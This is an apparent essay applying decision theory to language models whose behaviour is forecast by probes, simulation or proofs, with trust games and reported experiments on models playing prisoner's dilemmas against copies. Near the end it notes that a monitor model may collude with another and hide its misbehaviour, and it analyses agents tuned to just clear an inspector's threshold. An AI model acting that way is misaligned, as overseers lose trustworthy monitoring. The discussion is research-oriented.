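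Spencer and Wells also recommend taking both boxes, but they have a counterexample to causal theory. A predictor called the Frustrater offers an envelope containing $40 and two closed boxes, A and B, which together hold $100. If the Frustrater forecast that the player would take A, the $100 is in B, and if it forecast B, the $100 is in A. If it forecast the envelope, each box holds $50. Whatever the player believes about the forecast, the causal values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. Causal theory therefore never recommends the envelope. But whichever box the player takes will probably be empty, and Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the rational choice.

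Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Two calculators working out the same sum display the same answer, although neither causes the other to display it. Similarly, if a predictor has modelled a player's way of deciding, the forecast and the choice match because both depend on the output of the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), agents who follow the theory consider which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical action would. In Newcomb's problem, the output "one box" goes with a full box, so the theory recommends taking one box. An imperfect model or a random element in the player weakens the dependence but does not remove it.

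### Reading the player at different times

Suppose the player is a reasoning model that tries to win as much money as possible. Its prompt explains the game, and it writes a reasoning trace before answering "one" or "both". The predictor might read the model's weights before the prompt exists, its activations at the end of the prompt, or its state after the settling point. For a human player, these would be like an interview years earlier, a brain scan just after they hear the rules, and a scan after they decide.

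| What the predictor reads | Still open after the reading | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory | Last chance to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, before any prompt | The prompt and the random draws | Take both | Take one, unless the model knows its own disposition well enough | Take one, if the forecast depends on its decision procedure | Before the reading, for example in training |
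| Activations at the end of the prompt | The random draws | Take both | Take one, unless the model knows its own propensity well enough | Take one, on the same condition | In training or in the prompt |
| State after the settling point | Almost nothing | Settle on one before the reading, but take both after it | Take one, unless the model knows what it has settled on | Take one, on the same condition | During the trace |

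Under all three theories, a model should commit to taking one box before the reading if doing so makes the predictor fill the box. A model that follows functional decision theory would aim to take one box anyway, but committing could still protect it from an unlucky random draw.

#### Weights

Suppose half of all models take one box under 80% of the prompts that describe the game, and the other half under only 20%. The predictor can recognise the two kinds from their weights, and fills the box for the first kind. For a model that doesn't know which kind it is, taking one box has an expected payoff of $800,000 and taking both has one of $201,000, so evidential theory recommends taking one box. Causal theory recommends taking both, because nothing in the run can change the weights the predictor read.

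The forecast may also fail because someone changes the prompt afterwards. If a user adds a system prompt that makes a model of the first kind take both boxes, the model gets $1,001,000. A predictor who expected such a prompt would have left the opaque box empty. To forecast well, a predictor who reads the weights has to know both the model's disposition and the contexts the model will face.

#### Activations at the end of the prompt

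The activations at the end of the prompt are the same on every run, apart from rounding errors, so this predictor always does the same thing with the opaque box. If the model takes only that box on 90% of runs, the predictor fills it every time. In 100 runs, the model wins $1,000,000 about 90 times and $1,001,000 about ten times, when it takes both boxes. The predictor is right 90% of the time, but the choice on a particular run gives no further information about the box to anyone who already knows the model's propensity.

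A predictor could instead run the model once on the same prompt and act on the result. *How to formalize predictors* prefers this sort of predictor to one that has to foresee every source of randomness the player might use. If the model takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p, and the average winnings are

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1, so a developer choosing the model's disposition in advance should make it take one box every time. If the predictor instead fills the box unless the model is certain to take both, a model that takes one box on 1% of runs wins $1,000,990 on average, and one that does so on 0.1% of runs wins $1,000,999. There is no best propensity to take one box, because a smaller one always wins more on average, as long as it is above zero.

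#### The state after the settling point

Suppose that half of a model's traces lead to one box 95% of the time and the other half lead to both boxes 95% of the time. Its propensity to take one box is 0.5. A reading at the end of the prompt could not distinguish the two kinds of trace, but a predictor that reads late in the trace can fill the box for the first kind and leave it empty for the second. The expected payoff is then $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, even if the model knows its propensity. A late reading can therefore keep the model's choice as evidence of what is in the box, when knowing its propensity would otherwise remove that evidence.

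The late reading also changes what causal theory recommends, because the model's reasoning comes before the reading and can affect it. If the model reasons its way into the kind of trace that usually leads to taking one box, the predictor fills that box and the average winnings are $1,000,050, including the extra $1,000 the model gets by taking both boxes on 5% of runs. If it produces the other kind of trace, the predictor leaves the box empty and the average is $950. Causal theory therefore recommends settling on one box, since doing so causes the predictor to fill it. But once the reading is over, it recommends taking both, so the model has a reason to abandon the plan.

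### Knowing one's own inner state

Most philosophers think that evidential theory recommends one box. Spencer and Wells note that Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that it recommends both, using a form of the tickle defence. This defence applies when an earlier state of the player causes both the prediction and the choice, and affects the choice through an inclination the player can notice (the "tickle"). Once the player knows about the inclination, the choice provides no further evidence about the prediction. The player is then like the Scot who knows her nationality, and evidential theory recommends both boxes.

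The end-of-prompt predictor shows how much self-knowledge this takes. Suppose the model knows that its propensity to take one box is either 0.9 or 0.1, and that the predictor fills the box only in the first case. If c is the model's confidence that its propensity is 0.9, then

a = 0.9c / (0.1 + 0.8c)

b = 0.1c / (0.9 − 0.8c)

At c = 0.5, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so taking one box is far better. At c = 1, both are 1, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. But at c = 0.99, taking one box still has an expected value of about $998,900, compared with about $917,700 for taking both. Taking both would be much more typical of a model whose propensity is 0.1, so it would still be evidence that the closed box is empty. The recommendation changes only when the model is about 99.99% sure, so with these payoffs the tickle defence requires more than a rough sense of one's own inclinations.

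Complete self-knowledge may not be stable either. If the model follows evidential theory and becomes certain that its propensity to take one box is 0.9, it will conclude that it should take both. But then it will take both on nearly every run, so its propensity was not 0.9 after all. A predictor that foresees this reasoning will leave the opaque box empty, and the model will win $1,000.

Wolfgang Spohn resists the defence in another way. As Viger and colleagues describe his analysis, he places the decision at the time of the predictor's interview and makes it the common cause of the prediction and the later act, which leaves no earlier common cause for the player's self-awareness to screen off. Spohn admits that it sounds strange for someone to have been decided all along without having thought about it. His analysis seems a reasonable description of the late reader, but it fits the weight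 reader badly, because the weights existed before the problem was presented.

### Committing before the reading

One popular answer is that a player should commit to taking one box before the predictor's reading, but should take both if they are still free to choose after it. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* defends this view and suggests that people disagree about the puzzle partly because they imagine choosing at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats such conflicts as a general problem, in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems to suit their concerns.

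On this view, the timing of the reading is essential. If the predictor reads the weights, a plan the model makes during the game comes too late to affect the prediction. But if the predictor waits until after the settling point, the model can commit at any time in its deliberation before that point.

Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that it is uncontroversial that players who know about the game in advance should bind themselves to taking one box if they can. But binding turns the future player into an automaton that carries out the plan, so Schwarz thinks a rational agent might end up taking one box without ever rationally deciding to. On this account, the more completely training fixes a model's answer, the less sense it makes to ask which answer the model should choose during the run.

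Whether players should bind themselves before they know which game they will face is much less clear. In Schwarz's example, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original game. Everybody should take both boxes in the new game, but people disposed to take one box in the original win $1,000, while the others win $1,001,000. Whether the disposition pays therefore depends on how common each game is. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that real life resembles the original game more often, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy. That seems plausible for ordinary cooperation, but it is an empirical claim that can't be derived from the puzzle.

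### Paying for an intention

A player who plans to commit now and take both boxes later may not have committed at all. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this difficulty in a thought experiment. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives hours before the time for drinking, and the person is free to change their mind after that.

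Someone who plans at midnight to collect the money and pour the toxin away doesn't intend to drink it, so they don't earn the money. The rules also forbid hypnosis, binding contracts and other tricks that would force the person to drink. The person has an excellent reason to intend to drink, but knows that in the afternoon they will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than inner performances that people can carry out on command. This complicates the contrast between reading a decision and reading a disposition. If a decision forms an intention, as Mele holds, and an intention is a disposition, then a scanner could read a disposition that exists only because of a recent decision. Such a disposition differs from the one in a model's weights in how it arose and how long it lasts.

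The late-reading predictor creates nearly the same problem. A causal theorist should settle on one box before the reading, but can foresee that she will have a reason to take both afterward. If that reason would change her final choice, she has not settled on one box, and a good predictor will notice. Viger and colleagues describe a player who first convinces herself that she will take one box, then reasons that she must have convinced the predictor too, and so takes both. The predictor can foresee the second step and leaves the opaque box empty.

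Some unusual agents can intend to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, discusses Mele's character Ted, whose curse makes him drink any toxin he comes across. Ted controls only whether he drinks it intentionally, and he carries out his intentions unless he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. He can win the money, although he will have no justification for drinking. Rudy-Hiller concludes that the rest of us can't form the intention because we believe that, when the time comes, we will have no motive that could explain drinking the toxin intentionally. If training made a model carry out whatever plan its trace had reached, that model could similarly settle on one box, even though it would have no financial reason to stick to the plan once the reading was over.

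### Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that drinking the toxin can be rational. His main example is two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen first, and he is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour will help only if the farmer sincerely promises to return the favour, but the farmer can't sincerely promise to do something he expects to have sufficient reason not to do.

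If deliberating rationally means considering only the consequences of each act from then on, both farmers harvest alone and do worse. Gauthier thinks this counts against the usual account of rationality. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible. On his view, deliberating in a way that leads people to keep sincere promises is rational because it makes cooperation possible, and the acts they choose by deliberating this way are rational too.

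On Gauthier's account, an agent decides whether it is rational to keep a commitment by comparing how life would go if they kept it with how it would have gone if they had never made one. Drinking the toxin passes this test because being ill for a day and having $1,000,000 is better than having neither the illness nor the money. Carrying out a failed threat is usually irrational because it leaves the person worse off than if they had made no threat.

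In Newcomb's problem, this supports taking one box if the player committed to it earlier, since they win $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 they could have expected without the commitment. But a player who first hears of the game after the reading has made no commitment, so Gauthier's procedure seems to recommend whatever is best from then on, which is to take both boxes. A disposition that a developer has trained into a model doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the model didn't make the commitment itself.

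Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a person shares a desert island with someone who makes threats. The person has become disposed to ignore threats, which once saved their life. Just after a rescue party lands, the other islander threatens to blow them both up unless the person hands over a coconut. On one version of Gauthier's view, it would be rational to refuse and die, because acquiring the disposition had made the person's life go better overall. Parfit thinks this conclusion is absurd.

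If Gauthier said that a disposition justifies acts only while it is worth having, the argument would no longer support keeping promises that someone could secretly break, because that person would do better to lose the disposition just before having to keep them. In Newcomb's problem, the disposition to take one box stops being useful as soon as the predictor has finished reading.

Parfit also points out that the ordinary self-interest theory already recommends acquiring useful dispositions. He and Gauthier agree about how a player should prepare, but disagree about whether the act that follows is rational. Whether the act is rational may not matter much to someone designing a player, but it is the only question left for a player deciding after the predictor's reading.

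### Treating the choice as part of a longer process

Viger and colleagues defend taking one box without appealing to a separate commitment. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices have to fit together over time. On their account, the predictor succeeds by detecting signs of the process that leads to the choice, so the player's psychology causes both the prediction and the act. They would recommend taking both boxes if the predictor's record were just luck.

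They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. The ball has already left by then, but a golfer who plans to stop swinging at impact will hit it badly, because the two parts of the swing belong to one movement. Similarly, they think the interview and the choice belong to one process, and that a player who will take both boxes reveals this in the interview. If the player fell ill and a friend took their place, the friend should take both boxes, because the predictor never examined the friend.

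The argument explains why a good predictor is hard to trick, but it has a gap, because a player whose history points towards taking both boxes would also act coherently by taking both. Viger and colleagues accept that the last act doesn't cause the money to be there, but say it reveals what kind of person the player is. Causal theorists can agree with that and still ask why someone should give up $1,000 to reveal it.

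Viger and colleagues deny that a player who won $1,000,000 with one box would have won $1,001,000 by taking both, except in rare cases when the predictor makes a mistake. They think the player's history would have had to be different, and the box would then have been empty. But if the predictor reads a language model at the end of the prompt, two runs can be identical up to and including the reading and still end in different choices. If the box is full, one run wins $1,000,000 and the other $1,001,000. A model with a 0.9 propensity to take one box takes both on one run in ten. The golf comparison works better for a model that takes one box on every run, or for a reading taken after the random draws that settle the choice.

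### When it matters what the predictor has read

For a causal theorist choosing after the reading, it doesn't matter whether the predictor read a decision or a disposition, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. It matters before the reading, when the player has to change what the predictor will read. If the predictor reads a general disposition, a resolution about today's game may not be enough, since the predictor may give more weight to how the player behaves in other games. If it reads a fresh decision, a resolution might be enough if it lasts. If it responds only to a word in the prompt, the player would do better to get the prompt changed.

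Evidential decision theory uses only the correlation between the prediction and the choice that remains after the player accounts for everything they know. If the predictor read the player's propensity, no correlation remains for a player who knows that propensity exactly, but a strong one may remain if the predictor read an event later in the run. Calling that event a "decision" doesn't change the calculation. A correlation caused by a rounding error that affected both the prediction and the choice would count just as much.

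Functional decision theory gives the same recommendation whether the predictor has read a decision or a disposition, as long as the prediction depends on the player's own decision procedure. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever the prompt contains the word "prize", the procedure's output doesn't affect whether the box is full, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. The other two theories also recommend both boxes if the player has read the prompt and knows the rule.

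Some predictors are harder to classify, such as a text classifier that has learned from the model's past choices and forecasts its next one from the prompt alone. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that a predictor who only knows how a player has acted before is not running the player's decision procedure, so functional decision theory should recommend taking both boxes. A defender of the theory could reply that the same procedure produced the past choices, so if its output were different, the classifier would have learned from different examples and made a different forecast. How well this reply works depends on whether the earlier games were similar enough to count as the same decision.

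The critique also objects that the theory needs a sharp boundary where there doesn't seem to be one. A designer could make many small changes that turn a word filter into a text classifier, then into a rough model of the player, and finally into a full simulation. One of those changes would switch the theory's recommendation from two boxes to one. There may also be no fact about which procedure a machine is running. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It could be computing the negative of each sum, or the same sums in a notation where the minus sign means "positive".

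Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, focuses on a related problem. Functional decision theory requires working out what would happen if a procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give, and its proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. For a model with fixed weights, prompt and settings, the propensity is a mathematical fact, so asking what would follow if it were different is like asking what would follow if a correct sum had another answer.

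Even when the dependence is clear, the theory can recommend a terrible act. In the critique's example, a player must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right, and Right costs $100. A predictor who simulated the player, and errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right. The player can see the bomb, and the predictor has left a note confirming that the forecast was Right. According to the critique, functional theory recommends taking Left and burning to death. In the theory's defence, players disposed to take Left would almost never find a bomb and would nearly always save $100. But this player has found one, and the defence appeals to how the disposition performs on average. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed over the same kind of appeal.

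## Treating an inspected model as a predictable player

A refusal forecast puts a language model in the position of Newcomb's player only if someone acts on the forecast before the model responds and the outcome for the model depends on that act. The model must also have something at stake, such as a goal that the act helps or hinders.

Ordinary refusal screening usually fails at least one of these conditions. Suppose a developer's software returns a stock refusal whenever a probe's score at the end of the prompt is above 0.9. The software acts on the forecast but ends the run, so the model never makes the choice the probe predicted. Below 0.9, the model responds as it would have without the probe. A model answering a chemistry question may also have no goal that the screening affects.

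A much closer case is a company that shares its customer records with an AI agent only after checking whether the agent would leak them. The agent needs the records for its task, the company first decides whether to share them, and the agent can still leak them afterwards.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues state the condition formally in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In an ordinary learning problem, the reward depends on the situation and the action, while in a Newcomb-like one it also depends directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. In their example, if one self-driving car drove carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know and would treat it the same every day. Once people know that all cars of that type are careful, they cut them off more often, so the policy has a drawback that no single careful manoeuvre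 has.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds that players must have ample time to think after the prediction and know how accurate the predictor is. A reasoning model has time to think if the readout comes before its reasoning trace. But a model that nobody has told about the readout does not face Newcomb's problem from its own point of view, though the company still has to decide whether to trust it.

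### A trust game

Call the company the partner. If it shares the records and the agent later refuses a rival's request to leak them, the partner gains 10. If the agent complies, the partner loses 50. Keeping the records private gives the partner 0. When the agent's probability of refusing is p, sharing has an expected value of

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

This is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 0.833.

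Suppose the agent's goal is to earn money for its operator. The operator gets nothing if the partner keeps the records private, 10 if the partner shares them and the agent refuses to leak them, and 15 if the partner shares them and the agent leaks them. Once the agent has the records, leaking them earns an extra 5, which plays the same role as the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

The partner has to decide before the rival has written anything, so it can't take a readout on the actual prompt. It can write the request it is worried about, append it to the agent's current context, and take a readout from the agent's activations on that text. The forecast is useful only if it also holds for the wording the rival eventually chooses.

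Suppose that 90% of the requests the partner might face are clear cases and 10% are borderline, with the refusal probabilities below.

| Requests | Probability of refusal | Partner's average result from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | +8.8 |
| Borderline | 0.60 | −14.0 |
| All | 0.942 | +6.5 |

A readout that always forecasts refusal is right on 94.2% of runs, and a partner who relies on it gains 6.5 on average across all requests but loses 14 on each borderline one. With a readout that identifies the borderline requests, the partner can withhold the records in those cases and gain 7.9 on average. If the rival can look for the weakest wording, every request may be borderline, and the 94.2% figure is no longer useful to the partner.

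A calibrated score of 0.9 is high enough to justify sharing, because the partner then gains 4 on average. This is true whether the agent always refuses 90% of such requests and never refuses the rest, or refuses each one on 90% of runs. But in the first case, a better readout could pick out the requests that the agent always refuses, and sharing only on those would raise the average gain to 9. In the second case, no readout at the end of the prompt could improve on 4.

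#### An agent that aims for the threshold

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game with the same threshold. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If it cooperates, they each make $20,000, and if it defects, it steals the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot first and learn its probability of cooperating, but not what it will do this time.

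Bob does better with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than with one that always cooperates, because Alice would still lend to it. The same reasoning leads him to keep lowering the rate. At 85%, Alice just recovers the cost of the inspection. But once she has paid for it, she will lend at any rate above 5/6, so Bob can go lower still. Inspecting then no longer pays for itself, so Alice must either lend blindly or walk away. If she lent blindly, Bob would submit a robot that always steals, so she walks away and both get nothing.

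The result changes if Alice can learn what the robot will do on this occasion. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, an earlier paper, suggests that this could help establish trust. Kovařík and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes inspects, Bob usually has reason to cooperate, and both do better than without inspection. Inspecting probabilities can also help if Alice has a safer option that earns less. In their example, she would switch to that option if the robot's cooperation rate fell below about 88%. Bob would lose if she switched, so he has a reason to keep the rate above that level.

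The argument assumes a designer who can set the propensity exactly and wants to profit from betrayal. Few developers would fit that description, but the argument shows that a correct reading of a propensity can fail to support trust when somebody chose that propensity expecting it to be read.

### Readout, simulation and proof

The partner could base its prediction on a statistical readout, a full simulation of the run, or a mathematical proof about the agent's program.

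| Ground | What the partner learns | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical readout | An estimate of the propensity | Activations and a record of past outcomes | The agent or the request differs from the training data |
| Full simulation | The response on one run | The weights, the exact prompt, the seed and matching arithmetic | Any of these differs in the real run |
| Proof | That the agent refuses every request the theorem covers | A formal definition of refusal and a proof short enough to find | The theorem's assumptions don't hold in use |

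If the agent refuses each request on 90% of runs, a full simulation would raise the partner's average from 4 to 9, because the partner would learn which 10% of runs end in a leak. The simulation would have to use the same random seed as the real run, so the partner would need to control the sampler or know its random numbers in advance. With a fresh seed, the simulation would only draw one sample from the agent's propensity to refuse. The partner would need 17 refusals in a row to rule out a propensity of 5/6 or less with 95% confidence.

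Neal argues that nobody could predict a human's choice almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. But if the player and its environment were artificial, it would be easy to copy the player's state and run the copy on a faster computer.

Simulation also gives the agent a new reason to cooperate. If the agent can't tell whether it is in the partner's test or the real run, its response may determine whether the partner shares the records. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely and cares about the operator's earnings in both. Refusing costs the operator 5 in the real run, but in the test it leads the partner to share, which is worth at least 10. Refusing is therefore better by at least 2.5 on average, even for a causal decision theorist. Neal makes the same calculation for Newcomb's problem and finds that taking one box is better by $499,500.

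This argument doesn't extend to a statistical predictor that never runs the agent. An end-of-prompt readout is an intermediate case, because the partner runs the agent on the prompt but stops before it writes anything. The test produces no reasoning trace, so the agent can't influence the forecast through conclusions it would reach in one.

A proof would cover many runs at once. But for a language model, it would have to account for billions of weights and every wording of a request, and someone would first have to formally define a leak. The theory of such proofs was developed for much simpler programs.

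### Program equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the standard analysis both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. More generally, such programs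 can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other players could hold them to.

The comparison is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code makes the programs defect against each other, even though a comment doesn't change how a program behaves. An extra space in a language model's system prompt could have the same effect.

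#### Cooperating on proof

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sturdier program, DupocBot, which searches for a proof, up to some fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

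Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if their limit on proof length is high enough, although each seems to need a proof about the other first. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If a short enough proof of C existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so C would be true. Anyone who has the code can prove that conditional. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. A version of the theorem for bounded searches applies when the length limit is high enough, so the two programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have checked their version of this theory in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

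A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other could go on forever. Oesterheld (2018) offers a way to avoid this in *Robust program equilibrium*, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program of this type. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without starting another, and every program above it copies that. If ε is 0.05, the chain has 20 programs on average. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε their number can grow without limit.

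#### Why correlation isn't enough

Two models might both cooperate on 95% of runs because their developers used similar data. Their choices would usually match, but a developer who retrained one model to defect would gain, because the other would cooperate as often as before. In a program equilibrium, the opponent's action depends on the player's program, so changing that program changes the opponent's response.

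The dependence need not be perfect. Suppose each program relies on a test that flags a defecting opponent with probability d and wrongly flags a cooperative one with probability f, and that it defects whenever the test raises a flag. Against such a program, cooperating earns 2 − 2f on average and defecting earns 3 − 2d. Cooperation pays if

d − f > 1/2

The rate d has to hold for any program that a player might switch to, including ones that nobody has built yet. A refusal readout could have an excellent record because every model so far has refused, and still give the same high score to a model retrained to leak. For that model, d and f would be equal, and the readout would not deter its developer from retraining it. The program that the partner inspects also has to be the one that runs, so an operator who can change the system prompt after the inspection has not made a commitment.

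A readout gives much less information than source code, and Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to partial information. In their framework, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If the distribution always identifies the right program, the game is Tennenholtz's, and if it is the same whatever the opponent's program, the game is the ordinary one. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, with more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

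They regard this as a risk. If a developer uses one model to monitor another, the two may cooperate, and the monitor may hide the other model's misbehavior. A readout that helps a partner trust an agent could also make this kind of cooperation easier.

### Which unit is the player

"The agent" in the trust game could mean the weights, the weights together with a persona, or a single run. The partner's calculation depends on which one the inspection covers.

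Two copies with the same weights, prompt and settings have the same activations at the end of the prompt, so one readout applies to both. Other copies usually have different conversation histories and may have different personas, so their propensities can differ. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that an exact copy of an agent would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, and that agents rarely meet exact copies of themselves in practice.

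Watching one copy respond gives another kind of evidence. Suppose the partner thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent's propensity to refuse is 0.9 and a 20% chance that it is 0.4. The average is 0.8, which is below the threshold for sharing its records. If the partner runs one copy and it refuses, the chance that another copy will refuse rises to 0.85, which is above the threshold. If the first copy complies, the chance falls to 0.6. But if the partner already knew that the propensity was exactly 0.8, neither result would change its forecast for another copy, because the two runs use independent seeds.

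The same figures apply when a model plays the prisoner's dilemma above against an exact copy, if it is as uncertain about its own propensity to cooperate as the partner was about refusal. The probability that the copy cooperates is then 0.85 if the model cooperates and 0.6 if it defects. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating only if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.5, so here it recommends defecting. The difference would be 1 if the model knew its propensity was either 0 or 1 but not which, and 0 if it knew its propensity exactly. The recommendation therefore depends on the model's uncertainty about its own propensity as well as on the shared weights.

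What the player stands to gain also depends on whether it is a single run or the set of weights. A run ends soon after its response, so it gains nothing from the partner's trust unless its goal concerns something that outlasts it, such as the operator's earnings. The weights might instead have a stake in whether the operator keeps using the model. Neal raises the harder question of whether running a model and its duplicate on two computers produces one conscious being or two. The answer is just as unclear for a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors. The partner can ignore these questions because its gains and losses depend only on the response.

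### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the behaviour it describes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients comes true, because any forecast over 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or lower leaves the risk at 90%. A predictor trained by gradual correction therefore keeps moving back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its accuracy score would forecast exactly 70%, and the patient would not receive the extra care.

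Something similar could happen if a model read its own refusal forecast. Let r be the forecast and p(r) the model's propensity to refuse after reading it. A published forecast is accurate only if r = p(r). If the propensity is 0.95 − 0.5r, the only accurate forecast is about 0.63, so the partner in the trust game would keep its records private. If the model refuses 90% of the time when the forecast is below 0.5 and 10% of the time otherwise, no accurate forecast exists. An accurate forecast always exists if p(r) is continuous.

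Keeping the forecast from the model doesn't completely solve the problem, because any records the partner shares enter the agent's context and can change how it responds to the rival. The partner needs the probability that the agent would refuse if it had the records, so the rehearsal should include them. A public forecast could also help the rival, since low scores show which wordings are most likely to work.

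Hudson shows that a forecaster trained to be accurate can gain by misreporting when it forecasts the result of each possible action, because it can steer the decision-maker towards the action with the most predictable result. Scoring two forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is the other's loss, removes this incentive. A fixed linear probe has no such incentive, but developers may change their models in response to its scores, and training a model against a probe can change what the probe measures.

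### What models say and what they do

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about Newcomb's problem, so researchers can question them about it. In late 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. They found that models that scored higher on decision-theoretic reasoning and general ability tended to be more favourable towards taking one box. Those models are now old, but the trend seems to have continued. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which also found that more capable models were more favourable towards evidential decision theory.

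These results are mostly about what models say. A model can endorse cooperating with its copies and still defect when a task gives it a reason to.

#### Similarity and cooperation

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported tests in which nine models played the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten responses at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

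Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of responses at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. In their written reasoning, the cooperating models mostly aimed to maximise their own payoff and argued that a similar player would probably make the same choice.

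With the payoffs used above, that argument is valid on evidential grounds if the other player would follow a switch with probability above 1/2. But the similarity score has to be evidence of how the other player will choose, and many models did not check this. When told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

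So a model can cooperate because of a number that carries no information about its opponent. This gives a partner reason to doubt that a cooperating agent understands that a readout makes it predictable. The agent might refuse to leak the records because the word "predictor" appeared in its prompt, and behave differently when a real readout is in use but nobody mentions it.

The researchers computed similarity scores from the models' actual answers to other questions. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests produced about 72% of the possible gain from mutual cooperation, while scores based on very difficult exam questions, on which the models' answers differed a lot, produced almost none.

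#### Learning to defect against copies

Training can have the opposite effect. Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest value. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the predictor fills the closed box equals the probability that the agent takes only that box. For any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so an agent that keeps exploring can settle only on taking both. It then earns 5 per game, while an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

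Language models usually learn by other methods, but a 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found a related effect. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself with the same prompt. Each player received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector usually received 2 and the other player lost 1. The training reinforced responses that did better than the average of their group of 16.

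Suppose 90% of responses cooperate. A cooperative response then earns 0.8 on average and a defecting one earns 1.8, so training reinforces defection. The same is true at every rate of cooperation, so training leads towards every response defecting and earning 0, when each would earn 1 if all cooperated. Along the way, it favors the reasoning "defecting is better whatever my copy does" over "my copy will do whatever I do".

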